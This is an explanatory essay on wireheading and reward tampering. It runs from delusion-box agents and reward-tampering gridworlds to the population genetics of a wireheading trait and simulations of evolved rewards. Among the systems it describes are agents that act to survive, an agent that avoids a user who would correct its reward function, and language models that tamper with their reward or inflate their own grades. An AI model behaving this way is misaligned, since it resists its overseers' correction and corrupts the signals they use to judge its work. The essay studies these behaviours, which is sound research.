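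Ring and Orseau reached a more surprising result when they placed the agent's program inside the world, which could read and rewrite the program and so destroy the agent. They compared the reward-maximiser with a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its program is still the original and 0 if it is not.

The argument uses a simple case in which the world can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets the delusion box to output zero. While the original program is running, its best choice is to make the box output a reward of 1. The reward is therefore 1 while the program is intact and 0 otherwise, which is the same as the survival agent's utility. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so the same behaviour is best for both, and a reward-maximiser with a delusion box acts as if its only aim were to survive.

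This result depends on several generous conditions. The agent already fully knows how its world works. For an agent that is still learning, Ring and Orseau only consider it reasonable to expect the same result. The box always works, and using it carries no penalty. The agent can also program the box and act on the world in the same step, so it can receive the maximum reward while running from danger. And it can replace the reward while leaving the rest of its observations intact, so it still sees the danger coming.

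Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder time because they must replace their view of the world with a fake one. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find or create a safe place, for instance by hiding or removing threats, and then turn on the box.

A creature that has to stop foraging to stimulate itself faces a similar trade-off. Suppose it starves after 100 steps without food, needs ten steps to find a meal and gets one unit of reward for each step of stimulation. If it never eats, it collects 100 units and dies. If it spends ten steps in every 100 on food, it collects 900 units over 1,000 steps. A farsighted wirehead would stop to eat, while one that looks only five steps ahead would keep stimulating itself until it was too late to find a meal.

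Wireheading therefore need not be suicidal, and a capable wirehead might guard its life carefully. But an agent can stay alive without leaving descendants. The survival agent's utility doesn't include children, so it would reproduce only if that made it safer. In Pichler and Cañamero's world, where reproducing endangers the parent, it would have good reason not to. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a related difference in AI systems: an AI that wanted developers to select it for deployment might give up reward to achieve this.

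The survival agent may also become too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe a world in which one action deletes the agent's program for a single step. Once the agent considers such a world likely enough, it never tries that action again, so it will not find out whether the action has become harmless.

### Would a planner refuse to wirehead?

Some researchers reply that a planner could understand the opportunity and still turn it down. Suppose the foraging creature gets one unit of reward per berry and expects to eat 50 berries. It could rewrite its reward function to give 1,000 units without any berries, after which it would stop eating them. If it judges this plan by the reward it would receive after the change, it will rewrite the function, because 1,000 is more than 50. But its current reward function values only berries, so if it judges by that function, rewriting scores 0 and it will keep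 foraging for the 50.

For Tomasik, the difference is whether the agent evaluates an action before or after the action has changed its standards. On this view, simple agents avoid deliberate wireheading because they do not know how, and sophisticated ones avoid it because they see that it would defeat their present goals. Tomasik calls the argument speculative.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives a worked example of an agent that first learns a model of its world and then calculates utility from the state of that model, instead of directly from its observations. The world has three hidden on/off variables that normally move through a fixed cycle, with a 1 percent chance at each step that one of them goes wrong. The agent can observe two of the variables and gets utility for matching the third. It also has a delusion box that lets it set both observations to any values.

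Using the box would not raise this agent's utility, so it leaves the box alone. Its model predicts that fake observations would make it lose track of the cycle and match the third variable less often. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, the agent would have no incentive to keep observing once it had learned how that world works. The argument is an example, not a general proof, and the designer must know enough about the world to specify what the agent should value.

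In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard applied the same reasoning to people. He wrote that he avoids methamphetamine because addiction would make him stop valuing his health and relationships, which he values now.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives a more formal version. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and θ_t the agent's reward function at that time. A standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_t), so it can gain by changing θ. An agent that decides at time k by its current goals maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_k) over future states, and θ_k is already fixed.

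In a gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the designer wants the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can change the function by stepping on certain tiles, and a user will correct the function if the agent passes by. The standard agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. Another agent judges by its current goals and foresees how a change to the function would affect its later choices. It avoids both the tiles and the user and keeps collecting rocks.

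This agent does not wirehead, but it protects a mistaken goal. An evolved creature that planned this way might do the same with a vestigial reward. The descendant that still chases red pebbles would refuse to tamper with its reward signal, and it would also refuse to give up its interest in pebbles. Judging by present goals is no defence against proxy-seeking. (An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user, and in the gridworld it ends up collecting diamonds.)

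Tyler points out in *The Wirehead Problem* that judging changes by current goals is only half of the solution, because the goals must also refer to the real state that the agent is supposed to bring about. A machine whose goal is to lower the readings of some thermometers may put them in liquid nitrogen, which would fully satisfy that goal. If the goal is a high reward signal, an agent that judges changes by its current goal will favour wireheading. In the formal version of this point in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a utility function defined by the reward signal favours self-delusion, while one defined by the actual state of the world, independently of the delusion, gives no incentive for it.

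Basing the reward on beliefs helps only if the agent can't edit those beliefs. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that receives reward for believing a room is tidy, and finds where its memory stores this belief. Tomasik thinks animals have some protection because their brains lack direct connections for rewriting beliefs at will. An animal running from a predator can't decide to believe it is resting on a beach.

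Present-goal evaluation is therefore a good defence for a planner that values things in the world and understands what tampering would do. It does not prevent accidental wireheading, because a trial-and-error learner does not evaluate the change. The learner just becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded.

### Do learners come to want reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Reward changes an agent by strengthening the processes that led to the reward. If an AI puts rubbish in a bin and a person then presses a reward button, learning strengthens whatever made the AI notice the rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. It doesn't automatically strengthen thoughts about the button, since the AI may not have had any.

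Suppose this AI later learns how the button works. It could predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more. But Turner argues that by then it cares about putting rubbish away, so it would leave the button alone because it would see that becoming a button-presser would leave rubbish on the floor. This is present-goal evaluation again, but Turner also offers an account of how the present goals would come to be about the world.

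Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected organisms for fitness without producing organisms that pursue fitness. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably goes with reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek the goal, agents that seek red things and agents that seek reward.

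Turner limits the argument mainly to algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, such as PPO, and accepts that AIXI would wirehead because it is designed to maximise reward explicitly. Ring and Orseau's agents and those of Majha and colleagues are also designed this way, so Turner's argument does not contradict their results. How many practical algorithms resemble these agents is disputed. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target.

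*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* later revised part of Turner's argument. The original essay assumed that an agent would form other goals before it had any concept of reward. But language models know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking AI more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect it to arise spontaneously. As evidence, Turner cites an experiment designed to lead a language model step by step into tampering with its own reward function. The model tampered with it in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

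Creatures in artificial worlds have no such head start, so the original argument may apply better to them than to language models. But that argument is about an agent's goals, and an agent can wirehead without having reward as a goal. Africa and Ting trained their models with REINFORCE, one of the algorithms that Turner's argument covers. A model can get into the habit of writing high grades without pursuing reward or even representing it. Metoyer's agents, trained with PPO, did not behave like determined reward-seekers, but access to the reset still ruined their performance.

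Turner also accepts that if an agent hits the button by accident early in training, learning would make it more likely to hit the button again. Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. A designer can do that, but in a world with only births and deaths, nobody controls when a young creature first comes across its button.

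## What does survival selection do to a wireheading trait?

If nobody keeps the button out of reach, the main remaining protection is that wireheads may leave fewer descendants. Tomasik calls wireheading maladaptive for this reason. An organism may find a drug by accident, but if the drug is common enough, Tomasik expects selection eventually to favour organisms that don't find it very rewarding. Population genetics, the mathematics of how inherited traits spread and disappear, can be used to estimate how common the drug must be and how long this selection might take. It also identifies several cases in which the trait persists.

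### How quickly the trait declines

In a simple model, agents reproduce asexually, so each child is a copy of its parent apart from mutations. All agents breed at the same time and then die. Some carry an inherited wireheading trait. Births are proportional to time spent foraging, and wireheading takes up a fraction f of the time a carrier would otherwise forage, so a carrier has 1 − f times as many births as a non-carrier. The selection coefficient, s, is the fraction by which a trait lowers its carriers' fitness relative to non-carriers, so here s = f.

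When generations don't overlap, the ratio between the two types' growth per generation determines how their relative numbers change, as Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, explains. The odds of carrying the trait, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers, therefore shrink by the same factor every generation:

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 − s)^t

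The equation is standard, but its application to wireheading is an illustration. The numbers in the examples that follow are also illustrative and do not come from any simulation.

Suppose wireheading takes a tenth of foraging time, so s = 0.1, and half the population carries the trait. The odds start at 1. A share of 1 percent corresponds to odds of 1/99, and 0.9^t reaches 1/99 when

t = ln(99) / −ln(0.9) ≈ 43.6

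So the trait's share of the population falls from 50 percent to 26 percent after 10 generations, 11 percent after 20, and 1 percent after about 44.

Selection of this strength occurs in real organisms. *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution* applies the same formula to strains of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that fruit flies inherit from their mothers. In populations that researchers exposed to a virus, the selection coefficient against the losing strains was about 0.26, and a rival strain had taken over completely by generation 20. With s = 0.26, the formula takes a trait from half the population to 1 percent in about 15 generations. Weaker selection also works, given time. In *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, a strain with a raised mutation rate came close to extinction in about 150 generations in asexual populations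 of haploid yeast, which has one copy of each gene. The estimated s was only 0.031. (The researchers derived that figure from the decline itself, so it illustrates the formula without testing it.)

Not every carrier will find the hack. If a fraction q of carriers ever does, and those that do lose a fraction f of their births, then s = q × f. This is one way to quantify Tomasik's "common enough". If one carrier in a hundred finds the hack and loses a tenth of its births, then s = 0.001, and the trait takes about 4,600 generations to fall from half the population to 1 percent.

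### Mutation and chance

Even strong selection doesn't clear the trait out for good, because mutation keeps producing new carriers. Let u be the fraction of agents that mutation makes susceptible each generation, and p the share of the population that is already susceptible. While p is small, mutation adds about u to it each generation and selection removes about s × p. The two cancel when

p = u/s

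which Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, call the classic expression for this balance. With u = 0.001 and s = 0.1, about 1 percent of agents are susceptible at any time. In a population of 150 that's an average of one or two agents, and often none.

The trait is much more common at equilibrium when agents rarely encounter the hack or when it barely reduces their fitness. The simple formula assumes that carriers are uncommon, so it breaks down when the selection coefficient s is as small as the mutation rate u. If both are 0.001 and mutation back to resistance is equally frequent, a version without that assumption predicts that about 38 percent of agents carry the trait, however large the population.

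In a small population, luck can matter more than mutation or selection. Agents with the same fitness can leave different numbers of descendants, which randomly changes how common a trait is. This is called genetic drift. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* gives the usual threshold for a haploid population, in which selection cannot eradicate a harmful variant unless its disadvantage exceeds 1/N_e. N_e is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. For an idealised population of 150 agents, the threshold is about 0.007, so a wireheading trait with s = 0.1 is far above it and one with s = 0.001 is far below.

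Suppose s = 0.001 and half of the 150 agents carry the trait. In one generation, selection lowers the carriers' share by about 0.025 percentage points, while random drift typically moves it up or down by about 4 points. Over 400 generations, selection alone would lower the odds by only a third, taking the share from 50 to 40 percent. Drift will probably eliminate either the carriers or the non-carriers long before then. The standard formula gives the wireheading trait a 46 percent chance of taking over the whole population, only slightly less than the 50 percent chance of a harmless trait. With s = 0.1, the chance would be below one in a million.

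*Molecular Population Genetics* notes that the same mutation can be effectively neutral in one species and subject to selection in another with a larger effective population. Among 15,000 agents, the threshold for effective neutrality would be about 0.00007, so selection would easily act on s = 0.001.

Where drift outweighs selection, the frequency of a trait depends heavily on the direction of mutation. Tanaka and Wahl point out that in very small populations the average frequency approaches u/(u + v), where u is the rate of mutation toward the trait and v is the rate of mutation back, regardless of how much the trait reduces fitness. Suppose resistance to wireheading depends on a delicate arrangement, such as a reward circuit that the agent can't easily reach, and that mutations break this arrangement ten times as often as they restore it. Then the long-run average would be 91 percent susceptible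 agents, though at any given moment a small population would tend to consist almost entirely of one type.

### When selection has nothing to work on

Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, list the minimal conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, the variation must correlate with fitness, and offspring must tend to inherit their parents' traits. A wireheading habit can harm an agent and still fail to meet these conditions.

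If every agent wireheads for a tenth of its foraging time, every agent loses a tenth of its births, so none has an advantage over the others and selection does not reduce wireheading. Selection also does not reduce it if agents differ only by luck. An agent that never happens to touch its button will have more children than one that does, but its children are no less likely to touch theirs.

The effect of selection may also depend on whether the weakness is in a part of the agent that can mutate. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), agents inherit the weights of their reward function but all learn with the same algorithm, PPO. Mutation could change a reward weight that made such an agent easy to trap, but it could not repair a flaw in PPO. At best, selection might compensate for the flaw indirectly, for example by favoring a reward function that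 makes the trap's location unpleasant.

The model equates s with lost foraging time, but selection acts on lost births, and some hacks cause few of those. An agent might stimulate itself only while it waits for food to grow back or hides from a predator, and it could then spend a third of its life wireheading with an s close to zero. Mistral-7B is a rough parallel, since it kept getting most of its arithmetic right while it inflated its own grades.

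If food is so plentiful that an agent can eat its fill in a few steps, and it must then wait before it can give birth again, it can spend the wait on stimulation without having fewer offspring. This can't last if food ultimately limits the population, because well-fed agents multiply until food is scarce and time spent on stimulation again means less food. Food can stay plentiful only if something else, such as space or predators, limits the population.

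Chevin gives an example in which a mutant population grows by 9 percent a generation and the original type by 8 percent, but both stop growing at 100,000 individuals. As the population approaches this limit, s tends to zero. Likewise, a wirehead whose only disadvantage is slower breeding would become a smaller share of the population while the world filled up, and then its share would stop falling. But if deaths kept opening up places in the full world, and faster breeders took more of them, the wirehead's share would keep falling.

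### Starting late

The age at which an agent starts wireheading also matters. An agent that wireheads full time has the same fitness from then on as a dead one, so biologists' work on ageing applies almost directly. *Mutation Accumulation May Be a Minor Force in Shaping Life History Traits* states the biologist W. D. Hamilton's result that, in a population that is not growing, selection on mortality at a given age is proportional to the reproduction that remains at that age. The calculation weights reproduction at each later age by the chance of living that long.

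Now suppose that agents breed repeatedly over their lives. At every step, each adult has the same chance of breeding and a 10 percent chance of dying. At the start of adulthood, a fraction 0.9^a of an agent's expected reproduction lies more than a steps ahead. A trait that made agents abandon everything for the button after 22 steps would therefore reduce their fitness by only about 10 percent. The reduction would be 1 percent if the trait took effect after 44 steps and 0.1 percent after 66, which is small enough for drift to dominate in a population of 150. These losses are small because adults live only ten steps on average, so most would die before the trait took effect.

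*The hyperfunction theory* suggests Huntington's disease as a human example of harm that comes too late to face much selection. The disease is relatively common even though a dominant mutation causes it, possibly because it does not develop until mid-life.

But selection can still act against a trait whose harm comes late on average. *Negative Selection on BRCA1 Susceptibility Alleles Sheds Light on the Population Genetics of Late-Onset Diseases and Aging Theory* models a range of late-onset diseases and finds considerable selection against the responsible gene variants across that range. One reason is that the age of onset varies, and some carriers fall ill while still young enough to have children.

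The time at which agents start wireheading by accident would probably vary at least as much. If the same agents have a 1 percent chance of finding the button at each step, the average wait is about 100 steps, ten times the average adult life. If every agent started at exactly 100 steps, they would lose almost no fitness on average. With a constant 1 percent chance, some agents start early, and the average loss is about 8 percent of fitness, enough for selection to act quickly. An agent that could find the button only after long experience, or with a skill that develops late, would be a better candidate for the exception.

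Researchers disagree about whether selection must weaken with age. *The selection force weakens with age because ageing evolves and not vice versa* reports that the decline is inevitable in Hamilton's model only under restrictive assumptions about how mutations act. The example above assumes that late reproduction counts for less because few agents live that long.

### Hacks that help

A wireheading trait might also benefit its carriers. For example, a gene that made rewards feel stronger could speed up learning but also make the button harder to resist. If faster learning raised births by 5 percent and wireheading lowered them by 3 percent, carriers would have 1.05 × 0.97 ≈ 1.02 times as many offspring as others, so selection would spread the trait despite the harm from wireheading.

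Such trade-offs evolve more easily when the harm comes late. According to *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, mutations that help early in life and do damage later may increase fitness overall, because later damage reduces fitness less. Selection would still favour a further mutation that kept the fast learning and removed the attraction of the button, but that mutation might take a long time to appear if both traits came from the same circuit.

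The wider setting can also reverse the sign of s. The mutator yeast that nearly disappeared from haploid populations became more common in diploid ones, which have two copies of each gene, with an estimated advantage of 0.023. Measuring the trait only in haploids would have led to the wrong prediction for diploids. The self-preserving wirehead could be a similar case. It has no interest in having children, but if its species bred by reflex, it might have more of them because it took extra care to stay alive.

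### Persistence without reproduction

All of this assumes that agents reproduce. Some processes select only for persistence, and a wirehead may do very well under them.

The biologist Ford Doolittle argues that natural selection can work through survival alone. Hermida and Okasha illustrate the idea with a population of potentially immortal things that never reproduce or compete. Some acquire changes that make them last longer, and over time the things with those changes make up a growing share of the survivors. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Hermida and Okasha still accept it as a form of natural selection, but they reject Doolittle's extension of the argument from a population to a single thing.

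Suppose a population starts with 50 cautious wireheads and 50 foragers that take risks, and none of them reproduce. If 1 percent of the wireheads and 2 percent of the foragers die at each step, about 18 wireheads and 7 foragers will remain after 100 steps, so wireheads will make up 73 percent of the population. Wireheads died out in the earlier examples because they left no offspring, but that is no disadvantage here because the foragers leave none either.

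Such a process is also poor at improving anything. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* notes that without replication and new mutations, the process may only be able to sort the variation present at the start. If every agent began as a wirehead, sorting would never produce one that wasn't.

Selection through births and deaths tests agents independently of their reward, but some evolving populations have no such test. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolves a population of reward functions, each a small computer program paired with a policy trained on it. A pair survives if its policy does better than random behaviour and no other policy in the population scores higher on its reward. Language models then write new rewards, often based on the survivors. The aim is a varied set of learnable behaviours, and survival depends on mastering one's own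 reward. If tampering were possible, a reward for tampering would survive as long as its own policy was the best at tampering.

### When the whole population is susceptible

In the first example, ordinary agents could replace the wireheads. But a population may have no resistant agents, either because drift has spread susceptibility to everyone or because none of the agents' ancestors could reach the button. Selection alone can also cause the decline. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* mentions theoretical cases of "evolutionary suicide", in which selection drives a population extinct even in a stable environment.

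A population can survive even if every agent wireheads. If agents forage less, the population may shrink until each agent gets enough food despite wireheading. It risks extinction if agents would leave too few offspring to replace themselves even without competition. Suppose an agent that doesn't wirehead and faces no competition leaves an average of 1.1 offspring, and wireheading takes 18 percent of an agent's foraging time. A wirehead then leaves about 0.9 offspring, and a population of only wireheads shrinks by 10 percent a generation. Starting from 150 agents, the expected number falls below one after about 48 generations.

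The population survives if a resistant mutant arises in time and its descendants take over, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, analyse the case of a sudden change in the environment and a single gene that can save the population. Let N be the starting population, d the fraction by which it shrinks each generation, and u now the rate of mutation to resistance. The expected number of resistant mutants before extinction is

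N × u + N × (1 − d) × u + N × (1 − d)² × u + … = N × u/d

Most of these mutants leave no lasting line of descent, because a single agent can easily die childless whatever its advantages. If the resistant type grows by a fraction g per generation, each mutant has a chance of roughly 2g of founding a lineage that lasts. The probability that at least one succeeds is about

P(rescue) = 1 − exp(−2g × N × u/d)

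For 150 agents with u = 0.001, d = 0.1 and g = 0.1, the expected number of mutants is 1.5, and each has a 2g, or 20 percent, chance of rescuing the population. The probability of rescue is therefore 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26 percent. The factor 2g is accurate only for small g, and Orr and Unckless also give a more exact version that lowers the probability of rescue to 24 percent.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a few agents are already resistant. If half the population were resistant, this same trait would have s = 0.18 and fall to 1 percent in 23 generations. When every agent has the trait, the population dies out about three times in four.

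The odds improve quickly in larger populations and worsen if the decline is steep. With u and g as before, the formula gives:

| Starting population | Chance of rescue, shrinking 10% a generation | Chance of rescue, shrinking 50% a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 26% | 6% |
| 500 | 63% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 45% |

In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, bacterial populations facing an otherwise lethal antibiotic shrank and then recovered, following the U-shaped path that the theory predicts. Larger populations recovered more often, as did more genetically diverse ones.

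Diversity helps because a population that already contains a resistant agent doesn't have to wait for a mutation. In the example with 150 agents, one resistant agent at the start raises the chance of rescue from 26 to 39 percent, and five raise it to 73 percent. Orr and Unckless's equations imply that populations saved by a single such agent still shrink before they recover, with their average size falling to a low of about 55 after 17 generations.

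Resistance may be a disadvantage before the button appears, since an agent that responds less to reward may learn more slowly. Tanaka and Wahl found that when the gene needed for survival is mildly harmful before it is needed, extinction risk can be highest for populations of intermediate size. Very large populations have many copies of the gene and produce more by mutation. In very small populations, selection is too weak to keep the gene rare, so nearly every member may carry it by chance. In populations of intermediate size, selection is just strong enough to remove the gene before it is needed.

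Inherited preferences have caused extinctions in simulation. *The Evolutionary Consequences of Disrupted Male Mating Signals* modelled guppies after pollution had weakened the males' displays. Females with an inherited preference for strong displays refused the available males, and when that preference mutated slowly, 1,568 of 8,000 runs ended in extinction. These females weren't wireheading, but their population, like one with a wireheading trait, had to lose an inherited motivation before it died out.

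Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that when learning falls into a trap, evolution eventually recovers by changing the learning process or by abandoning it in favour of more successful lineages. That is a fair description when other lineages exist. An isolated population of 150 wireheads has no other lineage unless mutation produces one, and without it the whole population dies out. Of 100 such populations, about 26 survive to the end, all full of resistant agents. A researcher who looked only at these survivors could easily conclude that survival selection cures wireheading.

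## Which rewards evolve when there are only births and deaths?

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated populations of about 150 agents, the size of the imaginary population in those examples. Agents inherited a reward function and learned from it, and no score determined which agents reproduced. A reward for food evolved, as one would expect. But some populations also evolved a reward for burning energy, and in one experiment most populations evolved a reward for eating poison.

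### A world of food and energy

The agents are discs on a flat, walled area. Each has a motor on either side of its body and sensors that cover the 120 degrees in front of it, and eats food by touching it with its front. New food grows in random places, and each piece gives one unit of energy. An agent burns 0.001 units per step at rest and about 0.0033 with both motors at full force, so one piece of food lasts 1,000 steps at rest but only about 300 at full force.

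At every step each agent runs a small risk of dying, which rises as its energy falls and as it ages. It also has a small chance of producing a child, which gets 40 percent of its energy. That chance rises with energy:

b(e) = 0.0004 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × e))

Here e is the agent's energy. With 20 units, the chance is about 0.035 percent per step, compared with 0.02 percent at zero. The preprint omits the minus sign from this formula, which would cut the chance at 20 units to about 0.005 percent and make the best-fed agents the least fertile. The surrounding text contradicts that, so the omission looks like a misprint. The formula is still worth checking against the published version, which the OIST Neural Computation Unit's *Annual Report FY2024* (2025) lists in the proceedings of the 2024 Artificial Life Conference.

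Designers wrote both rules, so they decided how much energy matters.

The reward at each step is

reward = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × |a|

where n is the number of pieces of food the agent has just eaten and |a| is the strength of its motor output. The two weights, w_food and w_act, are the part that evolves. A child inherits them from its single parent with random changes, most of them tiny and a few very large, and the program keeps both weights between −10 and 10. Evolution therefore only has to set two numbers. Kanagawa and Doya expected it to make the food weight positive, like pleasure in eating, and the movement weight negative, like fatigue.

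A child inherits no skills. It starts with a random policy and improves it with PPO every 1,024 steps.

Kanagawa and Doya did five runs with different random seeds. Each run began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero. The population then stayed at around 130 to 150 for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

In all five runs, the food weight became strongly positive and was above 4 in most agents. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two, even though movement costs energy.

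A positive movement weight can dominate an agent's reward. If the agent's motor output has a strength of just 1 at every step, movement adds 10 × w_act to its reward over 1,000 steps. The average agent eats about one piece of food in that time, which adds 1 × w_food. If the weights are equal, the agent gets about ten times as much reward from moving as from eating.

### Did selection favour the reward for movement?

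Mutation alone can change a weight a lot. To see how much, Kanagawa and Doya applied 100 or 1,000 mutations to the weights without any births or deaths. The weights first clustered around zero and later spread towards the four corners of the permitted range. The evolved weights looked different from these, so Kanagawa and Doya concluded that evolution had taken place.

For food this is convincing, mainly because the weight came out positive in all five runs. If chance alone set the sign in each run, that would happen only once in 32 times. The size of the weights is weaker evidence, because mutation alone could produce weights as large as those that evolved. The mutations follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.02, so after t mutations, half of all lineages will have moved by more than 0.02 × t, ignoring the limits at ±10. After 350 generations, that distance is 7.

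The movement weight was positive in two runs and negative in three, which is about what chance would produce. The thousands of agents in each run add little evidence, because members of such a small population probably share a fairly recent ancestor. The movement weight could also have spread by association with the food weight. These agents reproduce asexually, so a lineage that spreads because of its food weight also passes on its movement weight, whether it helps or harms them.

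Drift explains the three runs that ended just below zero less well, because mutation alone would usually have moved the weight further. Selection may well have removed strongly negative weights, because an agent with one would learn to sit still and starve.

Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the positive weight was useful because it gives a newborn something to learn from before it has found any food. The timing makes this plausible. The average agent lived for 6,310 steps, long enough for about six rounds of learning, and ate about once per round. A generation took roughly 30,000 steps, nearly five times the average lifetime, so most agents probably died without reproducing. Anything that helped a newborn survive its first few rounds of learning would therefore have mattered a great deal.

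One result counts against this explanation. In another version of the world, food grew around one corner and moved to the next after the agents had eaten 1,000 pieces. If anything, exploring should have been more useful there, yet the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya think that learning matters more when food is concentrated in one place, and that this favours agents that save energy. Another possible reason is that children appear near their parents, so many would start life close to the food and need to explore less. Either way, the consistent result across runs suggests that selection can act on this weight when the environment favours one sign.

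When an agent is rewarded for movement, its motors really do push, and the reward function responds correctly to the push, so the agent isn't tampering with anything. The reward somewhat resembles wireheading because the agent can get it at any time without finding anything first. A newborn isn't hacking its reward if it finds food by moving around. An adult that can already forage but still burns energy for the reward would be proxy-seeking, and Kanagawa and Doya warn that the reward could disrupt such agents.

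Nobody knows how much this reward reduced its carriers' number of descendants, if it did at all. Drift can preserve a trait that lowers fitness by less than about 0.7 percent in an idealised population of 150, and the real threshold here was probably higher because so few agents had children. Kanagawa and Doya also chose levels of energy use that populations could survive. When they raised the energy needed for movement by half, five of ten trial populations died out within about a million steps, and all ten did when they doubled it. So the reward for movement persisted in an environment that was fairly easy to survive in, and a harsher one might have eliminated either the reward or the whole population.

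### When food is easy to find

Kanagawa and Doya also varied the size of the world, without changing the food supply, and the places where food grew. In the smallest world and in one where food grew around the centre, agents lived far longer than in the baseline world, and their rewards hardly evolved.

| World | Average lifetime (steps) | Food eaten per 1,000 steps | Food weight | Movement weight |
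|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small area | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear direction |
| Food around the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Almost no evolution | Almost no evolution |
| Baseline | 6,310 | 1.0 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Food that moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.96 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative |
| Large area | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Positive or negative, a little lower than baseline |

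The small world is only a quarter smaller than the baseline, but its agents lived 19 times as long. Kanagawa and Doya argue that selection was much weaker there. An agent that will bump into plenty of food whatever it does gains little from a reward that teaches it to look for food.

That is probably right, but long lives also mean fewer births, and the weights can mutate only at birth. The number of agents born in a run is roughly the population times the length of the run, divided by the average lifetime. That is about 230,000 agents for the baseline world and no more than about 17,000 for the small world, where the program allowed at most 200 agents at a time. Even without selection, weights that start near zero will stay near zero for a while because few mutations have happened. Comparing the worlds after equal numbers of generations would show how much of the difference is due to weaker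 selection.

An older model gives some independent support to the idea that a population can survive with poor drives, or none, if resources are plentiful enough. *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* compares populations of agents with and without internal motivations at three levels of food supply. With little food, both populations died out. With an intermediate amount, only the population with motivations survived. With plentiful food, both survived, though the motivated population grew larger. The motivations were inputs to the agents' neural networks, not a reward that trained them, so this is evidence about inner drives in general.

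Abundant food would let agents with a wireheading trait survive more stimulation. But new agents also replace old ones slowly when food is abundant, so a trait that needed many mutations would take longer to appear.

### Poor food and poison

In two further experiments, Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food, which the agents could tell apart from the normal kind, and gave it its own reward weight. This food provided only 0.2 units of energy in one experiment and was poison that reduced the agent's energy in the other.

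The weight for normal food became strongly positive in both. The weight for poor food drifted and ended anywhere from clearly negative to positive. Poor food does an agent no harm, but Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a negative weight may help agents concentrate on better food.

The weight for poison was positive in most runs. Rewarding poison is a better candidate for a harmful reward than rewarding movement, because movement at least helps an agent find food, and it is hard to see what the agent gains from poison.

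The preprint gives the energy lost per piece of poison as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another, which is also worth checking in the published version. The food limits fit 0.6 slightly better. Kanagawa and Doya chose them to keep the total energy supply roughly constant. The world with poison held up to 120 pieces of normal food and 40 of poison, and the world with poor food held up to 90 normal pieces and 30 poor ones. With a loss of 0.6, both worlds come to 96 units:

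120 − 40 × 0.6 = 96

90 + 30 × 0.2 = 96

These limits also show how an agent could like poison and survive. If it ate whatever it met, it would eat about three normal pieces for each piece of poison, gaining 3 units and losing 0.6. The poison would cancel a fifth of its gains (or 13 percent, if each piece takes away 0.4), still leaving a large net gain.

This may be drift again. Chance would make the poison weight positive in at least three runs out of five half the time, so the signs alone are no evidence that selection favoured it. But losing a fifth of its income should put an agent at a selective disadvantage. Perhaps the agents ate much less poison than this, since normal food gave them more reward, or perhaps the poison weight spread with a good food weight in the same lineages. Kanagawa and Doya don't report how much poison the agents ate. They conclude that one main reward, for normal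 food, leads the evolution of the reward function, while less important rewards can diverge in many directions.

### Prey and predators

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya's follow-up from 2025, has up to 450 prey and 50 predators in one world. The prey eat food and the predators eat prey, taking 60 percent of the victim's energy. Both species inherit their reward functions, and every newborn again learns its behaviour from scratch. The reward function has two new terms:

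reward = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × |a| + 0.1 × w_prey × s_prey + 0.1 × w_pred × s_pred

s_prey is between 0 and 1 and rises as the nearest visible prey gets closer, and s_pred does the same for predators. In prey, a negative w_pred corresponds to fear, and a positive w_prey is a social reward, because it rewards being near other prey. As before, all weights started near zero and there were five runs of about ten million steps, but mutations were much larger.

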